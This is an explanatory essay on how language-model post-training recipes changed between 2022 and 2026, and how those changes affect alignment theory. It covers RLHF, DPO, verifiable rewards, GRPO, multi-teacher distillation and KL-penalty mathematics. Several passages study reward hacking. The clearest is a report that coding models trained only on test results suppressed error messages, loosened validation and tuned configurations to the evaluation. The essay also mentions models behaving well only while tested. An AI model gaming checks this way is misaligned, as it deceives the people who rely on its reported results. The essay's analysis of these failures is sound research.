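# Alignment theory when AI training methods change every year

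## How post-training changed between 2022 and 2026

Alignment theory is the branch of AI safety research that tries to predict how an AI system will behave, especially in situations its training never covered. Developers can test a model on many prompts before release, but a model that works for days with access to a company's code and email will meet circumstances the tests didn't include. Some failures are also hard to catch with any test, such as good behaviour that lasts only while the model can tell it is being tested. Theorists therefore start from how developers made the system, including which text it learned from, which of its outputs earned a reward, and how far it could move from where it started. They use this to predict what the finished system will do, so their predictions apply only to systems made that way. For example, a theorem about systems that maximise a score fitted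 to human judgements does not directly apply to a system that earned its reward by passing unit tests.

Since 2022, developers have rebuilt the later stages of training about once a year, so a theoretical result can be out of date by the time it is finished. Developers use the word "recipe" for the ordered list of training stages that follow pretraining, with the data, objective and algorithm of each. Researchers can respond to these changes in three ways. They can model the current recipe as faithfully as possible and accept that the results will become outdated. They can look for results that hold across recipes, which usually means assuming less about training. Or they can try to persuade developers to train in ways that are easier to reason about. A result is recipe-specific if its premises hold only for particular stages of a recipe, and recipe-independent if its premises can still hold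 after developers replace those stages.

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token (a short word or a piece of a longer one) over trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. Post-training is everything after that. *Large Language Models Post-training* (Tie, 2025) defines it by its purpose of adapting a general text predictor to specific tasks and to what users require. Most of the changes in training methods have happened in post-training. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, judge that the shape of a recipe changed more in the year to June 2026 than in the three years before it. Both worked on open models at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), and they discussed the same technical reports that the survey covers in Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*.

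### Human feedback, 2022 and 2023

OpenAI's InstructGPT, from March 2022, set the pattern that many people still have in mind when they talk about training a chatbot. The method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three steps. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), people write good responses to sample prompts and the model learns to imitate them. Next, people compare several responses to the same prompt and pick the ones they prefer, and engineers train a second network, the reward model, on those comparisons so that it can score responses no person has rated. In the last step, reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the model in small increments to make high-scoring responses more likely. Tie dates RLHF to 2021 and its maturity to 2022, when ChatGPT made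 it famous.

The standard version of RLHF also subtracts a penalty from the reward that grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually a copy saved after SFT. Engineers measure this difference with the KL divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are equal and depends on the order in which they are compared.

This suited theorists fairly well, because they could write the RL step as a single optimisation problem: find the model with the highest learned score minus the penalty. Meta's Llama 2, released in July 2023, already complicated this. After SFT, its engineers ran several rounds of RLHF. Each round began with rejection sampling, in which they generated a batch of responses and trained on those the reward model scored highest, and then moved on to PPO. They also used separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. Still, the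 reward came from human comparisons, and a single model went through one sequence of training stages.

### 2024: direct preference optimisation and the first checkers

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, uses the same comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Given two responses to a prompt, it raises the model's probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the reference model's probabilities.

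By 2024 DPO had become a normal stage in open recipes. Llama 3, which Meta released in July of that year, went through six rounds of post-training. According to Lambert and Timbers, in each round engineers trained a reward model, sampled several responses per prompt, kept the best, ran SFT on those and then ran DPO. The best models from one round seeded the next. Engineers used the reward model only to filter responses, without any online RL. A theorem about a model trained by reinforcement learning to increase a reward model's score therefore did not directly apply to one of the leading open models of 2024, though some of the mathematics carries over because DPO is derived from the RLHF objective.

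Ai2 used a simpler sequence for Tülu 3, released in November 2024: SFT, then DPO, then a stage it named reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, a checker replaces the reward model. Lambert gives two examples in *Lecture 5* of his course on post-training. If the prompt asks for the sum of all primes below 20, a script extracts the model's final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it equals 77. If the prompt asks for a function that returns Fibonacci numbers, the script runs the function and checks that the tenth is 55. No such test exists for a request to explain opportunity cost, so RLHF still has to rely on learned preferences there. Lambert adds that the algorithms are the same in both cases and that he divides them cleanly only for teaching, because working recipes mix the two kinds of reward. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, used a similar mix of SFT and RL in its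 V3 model a month after Tülu 3.

For alignment theory, it matters more that the reward changed than that the algorithm stayed the same. When the reward comes from a model that predicts human preferences, training may find responses that score well because the model predicts those preferences wrongly. A checker that runs tests does not predict preferences, but it can still reward a wrong program if the tests miss the mistake. An analysis of one kind of error does not necessarily cover the other.

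### 2025: reinforcement learning moves to the centre

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. Its engineers first trained a pretrained model with RL alone, without SFT. The resulting model, R1-Zero, began to write out long chains of reasoning because these led to right answers. They used R1-Zero to seed the training of R1, which consisted of a small "cold-start" SFT stage, a large RL stage on reasoning problems, a second SFT stage on the best sampled outputs, and a final round of RL. Afterwards they trained smaller models on R1's outputs. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, credits R1 with making SFT followed by RL the dominant way to train reasoning models.

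The algorithm that R1 made popular is GRPO, group relative policy optimisation. For each prompt the model writes a group of answers, and each answer $i$ gets an "advantage" that compares its reward with the rest of its group:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Training then raises the probability of every token in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it in answers with a negative one. Suppose sixteen attempts at a problem produce four correct answers. The mean reward is 0.25, and each correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.7, while each wrong one gets about −0.6. If all sixteen pass or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, which is why engineers now filter prompts heavily for difficulty.

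Developers dropped several standard parts of the older recipes in the same year. Timbers observes in the Interconnects conversation that DPO starts to disappear from leading recipes with R1. Text generated by other models replaced human-written demonstrations, and SFT became preparation for RL. Lambert finds that developers also usually set the weight of the penalty for diverging from the reference model to zero, at least in RLVR on single-turn mathematics, and cites Magistral, Open-Reasoner-Zero and Skywork OR-1 as examples. He argues that the penalty is less necessary there because verifiable rewards hold up better than learned ones under heavy optimisation.

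Not all of these changes have been shown to be improvements. Lambert guesses that DPO helps most when a model's SFT data came from other laboratories' models and left flaws that a larger operation with its own data would not have. Ai2 kept DPO in Olmo 3, in November 2025, and got a good reasoning model. NVIDIA still used an old-fashioned RLHF stage in Nemotron 3 Super in March 2026, and Timbers says its engineers saw "pretty massive gains" from it. He suspects that some of the changes follow fashion more than careful experiments that remove one stage at a time. If he is right, assumptions about training that no longer hold can become true again, and a theorist who abandons work on RLHF or DPO because the leading recipes have moved on is relying on the preferences of a few dozen engineers.

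By the end of 2025, post-training also did not always involve a single model passing from stage to stage, as it generally does in theories of training. For DeepSeek V3.2, released on 1 December, engineers trained six specialist models by RL solely to produce SFT data for a seventh, general model, then finished training that model with one mixed GRPO run.

### 2026: many teachers, one student

The phone maker Xiaomi released a model called MiMo-V2-Flash in December 2025. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) introduced multi-teacher on-policy distillation, or MOPD. "Distillation" can mean training one model on text that another has written, and people often use it for copying a competitor's model. On-policy distillation is a more specific method in which the student model trains on its own outputs to match a teacher's probabilities token by token.

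1. Engineers put the pretrained model through SFT, which gives a general assistant. This is the student.
2. They train a set of teachers, each by separate RL on one domain. Xiaomi's domains included search, coding, tool use, mathematical reasoning, general reasoning and safety. An SFT model, or the student itself, can also serve as a teacher where nothing better exists.
3. The student writes a response to a prompt. This is the "on-policy" part, since the text comes from the student in its current state and not from a fixed collection of good answers.
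4. Engineers run the teacher for that prompt's domain over the student's text and record the probability that the teacher gives to each token the student chose. The teacher writes nothing itself.
5. They compare the two probabilities at each token, adjust the student towards the teacher, and return to step 3 with the updated student.

The comparison in step 5 takes the place of the GRPO advantage. For the token $y_t$ that follows the prompt $x$ and the earlier tokens $y_{<t}$, it is

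$$\hat A_t = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} + \alpha\, \hat A_{\text{outcome}}$$

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.4 and the teacher gives it 0.8, the first term is log 2, about 0.7, and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it 0.1, the term is about −1.4 and the token becomes less likely. The average of the first term over the text that the student writes, with the sign flipped, is the KL divergence from student to teacher, so the term is zero once the two agree. The second term, with weight $\alpha$, brings back an ordinary reward for the outcome of the whole response. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) explains that without a term like this, the student can do no better than its teacher.

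MOPD appeared for both technical and managerial reasons. One technical reason is what Xiaomi's engineers call the "see-saw" effect, in which training that improves one skill makes another worse. DeepSeek's engineers likewise report that mixed RL often degrades performance. Distillation also gives a much denser signal than RL. A unit test gives one result for a response that may be a hundred thousand tokens long, and the training algorithm has to spread that result over all of them, whereas a teacher scores each token separately. The managerial reason is that one team can work on the mathematics teacher while another works on the search teacher. Lambert and Timbers count this as a major attraction for companies whose post-training groups keep growing. It also helped that, according to Timbers, anyone with a working RL system needs only a few changes to run MOPD.

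On the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, MiMo-V2-Flash scored 89.3 before distillation and 94.1 after, compared with 93.9 for its best teacher. It showed similar gains in competitive programming. Across twelve benchmarks, the student matched or beat its best teacher on eight and fell short on four, so the results don't fully support the engineers' claim that the method preserves the strongest teacher's peak performance in every domain. On a web-search test, for example, the student scored 45.4 and the teacher 51.7. In creative writing, where the best "teacher" was the student before distillation, the score fell from 90.1 to 86.2, so gains in some domains still came with some losses in others.

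The design leaves open whether safety training will affect behaviour on other tasks, a question the older recipes did not raise. Xiaomi lists "safety alignment" as a domain alongside mathematics and coding. On a coding task, the student learns from the coding teacher. The safety teacher's caution can affect the student's behaviour on that task only if it generalises, inside the student, from the prompts that went to the safety teacher. A theorist in 2022 could assume that one score, applied to every task, covered both helpfulness and safety (or, with Llama 2, that two scores did).

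DeepSeek adopted the method for V4, which it previewed in April 2026. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), its engineers write that they kept most of the V3.2 pipeline but "entirely replaced" the mixed RL stage with on-policy distillation from more than ten teachers. They also changed the calculation. Xiaomi compared probabilities only for the token that the student had happened to pick. DeepSeek compares the full distribution over a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens at every position, which costs more but gives a steadier gradient. Its loss is a weighted sum of KL divergences, one per teacher:

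$$\mathcal L(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}\right)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the student and $\pi_{E_i}$ is expert $i$. No reward appears in this formula. Rewards shaped the teachers, and the student imitates what resulted.

DeepSeek also changed the rewards it used to train its teacher models. For tasks without a clear test, the engineers dropped the usual reward model and had the model under training grade responses against written rubrics, using RL to improve both its grading and its answers. They report that this took only a minimal set of human annotations. It also means that the network that learns is no longer separate from the network that scores it, a separation that theories of RLHF take for granted.

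NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Ultra, released in June 2026, with two rounds of MOPD using more than ten teachers. Its engineers found that teachers from substantially different training pipelines did not combine well. They hypothesize, as Lambert reads out in the Interconnects conversation, that such teachers have learned different styles of reasoning from different SFT data, so the student's text is unfamiliar to them and their probabilities become a poor guide. Timbers concludes from NVIDIA's results table that the student usually performs somewhat worse than its teachers. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives Nemotron-Cascade 2 and KAT-Coder-V2 as further examples of models made by training specialists and then unifying them.

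Other laboratories used different recipes in the same months. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, from January, was trained with SFT on text alone, then with RL on text and images together, and Lambert and Timbers found no mention of MOPD. Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, from June, went through three specialist RL runs, an SFT stage that merged the specialists by training on their written outputs, and one more RL run. Lambert and Timbers describe it as a conservative recipe, closer to R1 than to V4. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a smaller model, from May, that went through SFT and then four RL stages. Three of those stages used almost only problems with checkable answers, and most instruction following, along with chat and style, was left to the last stage.

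GLM-5, which the Chinese company Zhipu AI released in February, is harder to classify. *GLM-5* (2026) reports that its training included on-policy distillation, though Lambert groups it with Kimi K2.5 as a model without it. After SFT and three RL stages (reasoning, agent tasks, general behaviour), Zhipu's engineers ran a final step they call on-policy cross-stage distillation, using earlier checkpoints of GLM-5 as teachers to recover skills lost in later stages. Zhipu thus used the same technique as Xiaomi, but on a model trained in a single sequence of stages. The engineers removed the KL penalty from reasoning RL to speed up improvement, but for general behaviour they kept learned reward models, alongside fixed rules and language-model graders. They also added expert human writing, because training on model-generated text alone tends to produce verbose and formulaic prose.

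### Recipes published after June 2026

In the summer of 2026 Lambert guessed that the new shape would last on the order of years. The evidence over the next few months was mixed, and the most telling case came from Xiaomi, whose team had introduced MOPD to escape the see-saw of mixed RL. Its autumn report, *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), again relies mainly on a very large mixed RL run, described under the heading "You Only RL Once". After a short SFT stage, the run trains the model on coding (68% of tasks), aesthetic design, general tool use, cybersecurity and context following. Each step uses 1,568 prompts with sixteen attempts at each. RL for the larger of the two models cost $2.6 million, and that model's score on DeepSWE, a test of long software tasks, rose from 58.4 to 72.6 over the run.

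MiMo-V2.6 keeps distillation as the last stage but changes how it is used. It now serves mainly to extend the model to work where a reliable reward is hard to design, such as game development or scientific research. For open-ended tasks, some teachers are trained with SFT on synthetic demonstrations and have had no RL. In part of the training, the student now writes only the next turn of an interaction, and a teacher or a demonstration supplies the earlier turns. This is "on-policy" only in a loose sense, since the student did not write those earlier turns itself.

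The same report has evidence on how checkers fail. Xiaomi's engineers compared coding models trained on test results alone with models that also had a grader to judge the quality of passing solutions. Under pressure to pass, the models trained on test results alone increasingly suppressed error messages, loosened validation and made configuration changes aimed at the evaluation. The grader is a trained language model that inspects the code and ranks competing solutions. Training that was supposed to rely on verifiable rewards therefore uses a learned judge again, because those rewards were not enough.

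Three further recipes show how little agreement there is. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe from September, uses SFT and then separate RL stages for reasoning, instruction following, coding and agent work. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), the report on a small Meta model, puts on-policy distillation straight after SFT and RL last, the reverse of Xiaomi's order, and still includes reward models and RLHF among its RL objectives. *Micius-Flash* (2026) follows SFT with distillation from four teachers, but uses the KL divergence in the opposite direction from Xiaomi and DeepSeek. They penalise the student for producing tokens to which the teacher gives low probability. *Micius-Flash* penalises it for giving too little probability to tokens the teacher rates as likely, and treats only the teacher's top 32 candidates at each position individually, grouping the rest together. The two directions agree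 when the student matches its teacher exactly, but otherwise they produce different students, and a theorem about one need not hold for the other.

### Which premises lapsed, and when

The table lists five assumptions common in theoretical work on RLHF-era models and the year each stopped being true of leading published training recipes.

| Premise | Where it held | Year it stopped holding | Exceptions and returns |
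|---|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons supply the reward | InstructGPT, Llama 2 | 2025 | *Muse Glimmer 30B* and Nemotron 3 Super keep an RLHF stage |
| A learned reward model is the main target | InstructGPT, Llama 2 | 2025 (already a mere filter in Llama 3, 2024) | *GLM-5* uses one among three kinds of reward |
| A penalty ties the model to its reference | Standard RLHF | 2025, for single-turn reasoning tasks | Returning in long agent tasks, as in Cursor's Composer 2 |
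| DPO is a stage | Llama 3, Tülu 3 (from 2024) | 2025 | Olmo 3 |
| One model is trained in one line | InstructGPT to Tülu 3, and roughly R1 | 2026 (DeepSeek V3.2 in December 2025) | Kimi K2.5, *ZAYA1-8B*; GLM-5 until its last stage |

The changes don't divide as neatly by year as they seem to. R1's training sequence already had a branch, because it drew on R1-Zero. MiMo-V2.5, an intermediate Xiaomi model, has a partial substitute for the reference penalty. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* describes how the model's engineers included a frozen copy of the student among the teachers, to keep the student steady on prompts where the other teachers would pull it into unfamiliar territory.

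How long a theoretical result remains applicable also depends heavily on how narrowly the theorist states its premise. "The reward comes from a network fitted to human pairwise comparisons" stopped describing the leading recipes in 2025, but the looser premise that "some learned and fallible judge influences the reward" has been true every year since 2022. For example, MiMo-V2-Flash's engineers used a language model with rubrics to score helpfulness and safety, and DeepSeek V4's teacher models learned partly from their own grading.

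The post-training recipe also did not change on a single date, so a theorist who wants to model the current recipe has to decide which one to model. In January 2026, a theorist could have picked either Kimi K2.5 or MiMo-V2-Flash as the representative model, and the two would have led to different conclusions about whether specialists matter. In June, the choice was between Nemotron 3 Ultra and MAI-Thinking-1.

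The record covers only the companies that publish. It rests mostly on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A large share of those come from Chinese laboratories, which Lambert considers the most willing to share fine technical detail. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose little about how they post-train their strongest systems. Lambert and Timbers can say only that the closed recipes of 2024 used many stages of RLHF. Open reports are also selective, and Lambert warns that two laboratories may work more similarly than their papers suggest because each chose what to describe. Outsiders have no good way to tell whether the premises in the table stopped holding earlier in the closed laboratories or still hold there.

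### What stayed the same

Models still start with pretraining on text prediction, even though the rest of the recipe has kept changing. MiMo-V2-Flash was pretrained on 27 trillion tokens, and the two DeepSeek V4 models on 32 and 33 trillion. MiMo-V2.6 added images and audio after a first stage on text alone. Nearly every recipe then starts post-training with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), though R1-Zero is a famous exception.

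Developers also still use gradient descent. At each step, the training software computes how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, then moves the parameters in the direction that lowers it. The rule for taking that step has changed more. DeepSeek trained most of V4's parameters with a newer optimiser, Muon, in place of AdamW, which had been the usual choice. Xiaomi pretrained MiMo-V2.6 with AdamW, then switched most of the network to a variant of Muon because AdamW made poor use of the very large batches that its RL run needed. A theory of learning covers both optimisers if it assumes only some form of gradient descent and does not depend on the details of AdamW.

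The form of the RL update has also stayed constant, though less obviously. In PPO, GRPO and the token-level version of on-policy distillation, the model samples text, and training raises or lowers each token's probability according to a signed weight. Zhipu's *GLM-5* derives its distillation loss from its RL loss by replacing the advantage with the log-ratio of teacher to student probabilities. The source of the weight has changed, from a reward model in 2022 to a checker in 2025 and a teacher in 2026. This description doesn't cover SFT and DPO, which train on fixed examples.

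However, the two phases have become less distinct. Developers now add a "mid-training" stage, which still trains the model to predict text but uses a data mixture chosen with later stages in mind. Xiaomi included about 5% synthetic reasoning data in mid-training for MiMo-V2-Flash. For V4, DeepSeek filtered machine-generated filler out of its web data, then added records of agent behaviour in mid-training. By MiMo-V2.6, Xiaomi's mid-training mixture centred on agent work, and the company chose its mid-training optimiser to suit the later RL run.

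## The penalty for leaving the reference model

Theorists could solve the RL step of the 2022 and 2023 recipe exactly, because it only balanced reward against the penalty for leaving the reference model. Work built on that solution includes an account of fine-tuning as Bayesian inference, the derivation of DPO, and a theorem on when the penalty fails to protect against errors in the reward. Developers have since dropped the penalty from much of their reinforcement learning and DPO from most leading recipes. As a result, some of the theory no longer describes current practice, but its underlying algebra describes on-policy distillation nearly as well as it described RLHF.

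### The objective and its solution

The penalty is a KL divergence. For two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same outcomes,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|Q)$ is the average, over outcomes drawn from $P$, of the log of how many times more likely each outcome is under $P$ than under $Q$. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If $Q$ gives two responses probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and $P$ gives each 0.5, then $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|Q)$ is about 0.51 nats and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\|P)$ is about 0.37, so the order matters. The divergence is never negative, and it is infinite if $P$ gives any probability to an outcome that has zero probability under $Q$. RLHF puts the model in training first and the reference model second, so the average is over text that the model in training generates. Researchers call this order the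 reverse KL.

For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, let $\pi(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the model in training gives to the response, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ the reference model's probability, and $r(x,y)$ the reward. The RL step looks for the $\pi$ that maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\beta$ sets how much extra reward must pay for each nat of departure. Both terms are averages over the model's own responses, so they combine into one:

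$$J(\pi) = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

The denominator gives every response a weight, though the weights don't add up to 1. Dividing them by their sum, $Z(x)$, produces a proper distribution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Putting $\pi^*$ back into the objective leaves

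$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

$Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the unique best policy ("policy" is the RL term for a model seen as a way of choosing outputs).

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 under the reference model and rewards of 0 and 1. At $\beta = 1$ the weights are 0.9 and $0.1 \times e \approx 0.27$, so the better response ends up with a probability of about 0.23, more than double its old probability but still less likely than the other. Weakening the penalty to $\beta = 0.1$ raises its weight to $0.1 \times e^{10} \approx 2{,}203$ and its probability to more than 0.999.

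Under the formula, a response with zero probability in the reference model keeps zero probability whatever its reward. Two responses with equal rewards keep the probability ratio they had in the reference model, because the formula multiplies both probabilities by the same factor.

### Fine-tuning as Bayesian inference

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) observe in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that $\pi^*$ has the form of Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of some evidence and then rescales the result. The reference model is the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ is the likelihood, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior. If the reward is the log of the probability that a text is inoffensive, then $\pi^*$ at $\beta = 1$ is the reference model's distribution over texts, given that the text is inoffensive. RLHF searches for the network whose output distribution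 is closest to that posterior, a procedure statisticians call variational inference.

Korbak and colleagues argue for this reading by considering what happens without the penalty. The best policy then puts all its probability on the single highest-reward response, or spreads it in any way over those that tie for highest. They call this distribution collapse and stress that poor exploration or a faulty reward is not the cause. Even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, nobody would want a language model that writes one sentence. They also note that reward maximisation without a divergence term makes models repetitive and less fluent, while methods that minimise a different divergence, and do not count as RL, get results comparable to the penalised version. They conclude that RLHF works because it minimises a divergence, and that RL is a poor formal framework for fine-tuning language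 models. They admit that the Bayesian view leaves some findings unexplained, such as why reward during RLHF grows roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence.

Alignment theorists liked this result because a posterior is easier to reason about than the product of an open-ended search for reward. If a fine-tuned model is the pretrained model updated on some evidence, one can ask which kinds of text were already likely under the pretrained model and which of those fit the evidence, without supposing that training has created a new goal. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) relies on this reasoning. It also reports that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping the run once the divergence reaches a threshold. At the same divergence, runs with the penalty scored higher on the learned reward but did no better at what people wanted. It was therefore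 unclear how much of a model's good behaviour came from the penalty, even in the years when every standard recipe included one.

### The derivation of DPO

DPO comes from reading the same formula backwards. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

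Any policy is therefore optimal for some reward, and one can read that reward off the policy, apart from the term in $Z(x)$. That term is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can compute it. Rafailov and colleagues get rid of it with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard assumption about comparisons. It gives each response a hidden score and makes the chance that a person prefers one response to another equal to $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Both responses answer the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears in both scores and cancels in the difference. The loss for a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ is then

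$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

In the two-response example, the optimal policy at $\beta = 1$ has probabilities of 0.768 and 0.232. Its log-ratios to the reference model are −0.16 and 0.84, which differ by exactly 1, as the original rewards do. People who choose according to Bradley-Terry would prefer the better response 73% of the time, and a model that fits those choices with the DPO loss reaches the same policy as penalised RL.

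Rafailov and colleagues also prove that the change of variables loses no generality. Two rewards that differ only by an amount fixed for each prompt lead to the same preferences and the same optimal policy, and under mild assumptions every family of such rewards includes one of the log-ratio form. This is why theory about the penalised objective still applied after the first change of training method. When Meta's engineers used DPO in place of online RL for Llama 3, results about $\pi^*$ still described the target of their training, with the reference model and $\beta$ now inside the loss. These results described only the target, because the equivalence holds for a model that fits the preferences exactly, and a finite set of comparisons gives no direct information about most possible responses.

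### When the penalty gives no protection

A reward model is accurate on text like its training data, so developers thought it sensible to use a penalty to keep the policy near such text. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) find in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that whether this is enough depends on how often the reward model's error is extreme. They write the learned reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value of a response and $X$ is the error.

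A quantity is heavy-tailed if its chance of exceeding $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential $e^{-\lambda t}$. Their main theorem is that if the reward of the reference model's responses is heavy-tailed, then for any target average reward, however high, and any KL budget, however small, some policy reaches the target within the budget. One such policy raises the probability of scoring above a high threshold $t$ to $c/t$. This adds at least about $c$ to the average reward, and as $t$ grows, the KL divergence from the reference model goes to zero.

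For example, suppose the reference model's chance of a score above $t$ is $1/t^3$, and take $c = 10$. With $t = 1{,}000$, the new policy raises the chance of such a score from one in a billion to one in a hundred, and the penalty is about 0.15 nats. With $t = 1{,}000{,}000$, it raises the chance of a far rarer event to one in a hundred thousand. The expected score still rises by 10 or more, but the penalty is only about 0.0003 nats. If the chance is $e^{-t}$ instead, which is not heavy-tailed, the penalty is about 10 nats for both values of $t$. For heavy-tailed rewards, the sum $Z(x)$ is infinite and $\pi^*$ does not exist, so results that depend on $\pi^*$ do not apply.

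The theorem applies to language models because each step only appends a token and the reward depends only on the finished text. If the errors are heavy-tailed and true value is not, a policy can get arbitrarily high reward at a KL divergence close to zero from the reference model while being no more useful than that model. The opposite result needs stronger conditions. Lowering $\beta$ raises the expected true value without limit if value and error are independent and both light-tailed, and value has no upper limit.

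Kwa and colleagues then tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 texts written by a chat model, and ran an adversarial search for strings with very high rewards. The rewards looked light-tailed in nearly every test. The best string the search found was so improbable that a policy producing it 1% of the time would diverge from the reference model by more than 13 nats, for a reward gain of about 0.02. These results suggest that RLHF at the time was not in the catastrophic case, though nobody can search all possible strings.

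It also left a puzzle, because earlier experiments had shown that pushing hard on a learned reward eventually makes models worse. Kwa and colleagues' explanation is that real reward models seem to violate the independence condition. They conclude that the penalty alone cannot explain the success of RLHF. The theorem proves only that bad policies exist within a small divergence budget. Whether training finds them depends on the training dynamics, and Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would both keep growing. They also note that a bounded reward rules out the catastrophe.

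### Training without the penalty

The rewards in RLVR are bounded. A checker that returns 0 or 1 cannot produce a heavy tail, so the main assumption of *Catastrophic Goodhart* does not hold. Many developers then removed the penalty, for two reasons. One is that a verifiable reward is harder to over-optimise than a learned one. Lambert adds in *Q&A 3* that Ai2's models learned mathematics through RLVR without losing other skills. The other is that the penalty limits exploration. DAPO, a widely copied RL recipe, removed it to allow exploration in long chains of reasoning. DeepSeek, however, kept a penalty in R1's objective.

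The formula for $\pi^*$ gives some reason to think the penalty is still needed with a checker. Suppose the reference model writes an honest program nine times as often as one that games the tests, and both pass. The penalised optimum keeps that ratio. Without the penalty, every mixture of passing programs is equally good, so the outcome depends on details of the optimiser and on luck. The Xiaomi coding models that learned from test results alone drifted towards gaming in this way. A penalty might have slowed the drift, but Xiaomi compared different rewards and did not compare runs with and without a penalty. The penalty would also help much less on problems where the honest attempts fail and only the cheat passes, because the optimum then multiplies the ratio of cheats to honest attempts by $e^{1/\beta}$.

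*SAGE* (2026) argues from the multiplicative form of the optimum that penalised RLVR concentrates on what the reference model already does often, so that rare but correct lines of reasoning stay out of reach. This depends partly on $\beta$ and partly on sampling. If the only correct answer has a reference probability of one in a million, the optimum at $\beta = 0.05$ still gives it more than 99%. But a run that samples sixteen answers per prompt will almost never produce that answer, so it has almost no chance to reinforce it, even with $\beta$ set to zero.

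Experiments comparing training with and without the penalty have given mixed results, and the length of the run and the kind of reward seem to matter. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) tests GRPO both ways on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks rose from 41.5 to 53.4 with the penalty and to 54.0 without it, and which version scored higher varied by benchmark. The model stayed close to its starting point in both cases, so the penalty had little drift to prevent.

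*Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps the penalty for longer training runs because it was the most stable way to stop the model's outputs from losing variety. As the model moved away from the reference, however, the penalty came to dominate the loss and progress stalled, so the engineers periodically replaced the reference model with the current one. With these resets, the penalty still applies at every step, but it no longer sets a fixed limit on how far the model can move from where it started. If every phase reached its optimum for the same reward, the factors $e^{r/\beta}$ would multiply, and ten phases at $\beta = 1$ would end where a single phase at $\beta = 0.1$ ends. In the two-response example, the better response would finish with a probability above 0.999, compared with 0.23 after one phase at $\beta = 1$.

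*ARMOR* (2026) starts at the point where a run begins to over-optimise, uses the best model so far as the reference, and finds that the reverse-KL penalty does not keep training stable while letting the model improve. The reverse KL can stay small even when a model stops producing most of what the reference would write. If a model always gives an answer that the reference gave half the time, the reverse KL is only 0.69 nats. With $\beta$ raised to 1.0, the penalty suppressed all change, useful or not.

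The penalty seems to help somewhat where no checker exists. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) studies models whose reward comes from their own confidence. A small penalty, with $\beta = 0.005$, moderately slowed their collapse into short, uniform answers but did not stop it. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, describes a similar trade-off in TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal. A small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and his team settled on $\beta = 0$.

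Cursor's Composer 2 restored a penalty for agent tasks, but Lambert finds that the penalty is disappearing from agent recipes in general. Recent recipes instead limit the divergence between the copy of the model that generates text and the copy that learns from it. These copies can diverge during a long task because they run on different software and at different times. Limiting this divergence can stabilise training, but it gives theorists no information about how far the finished model is from the starting model.

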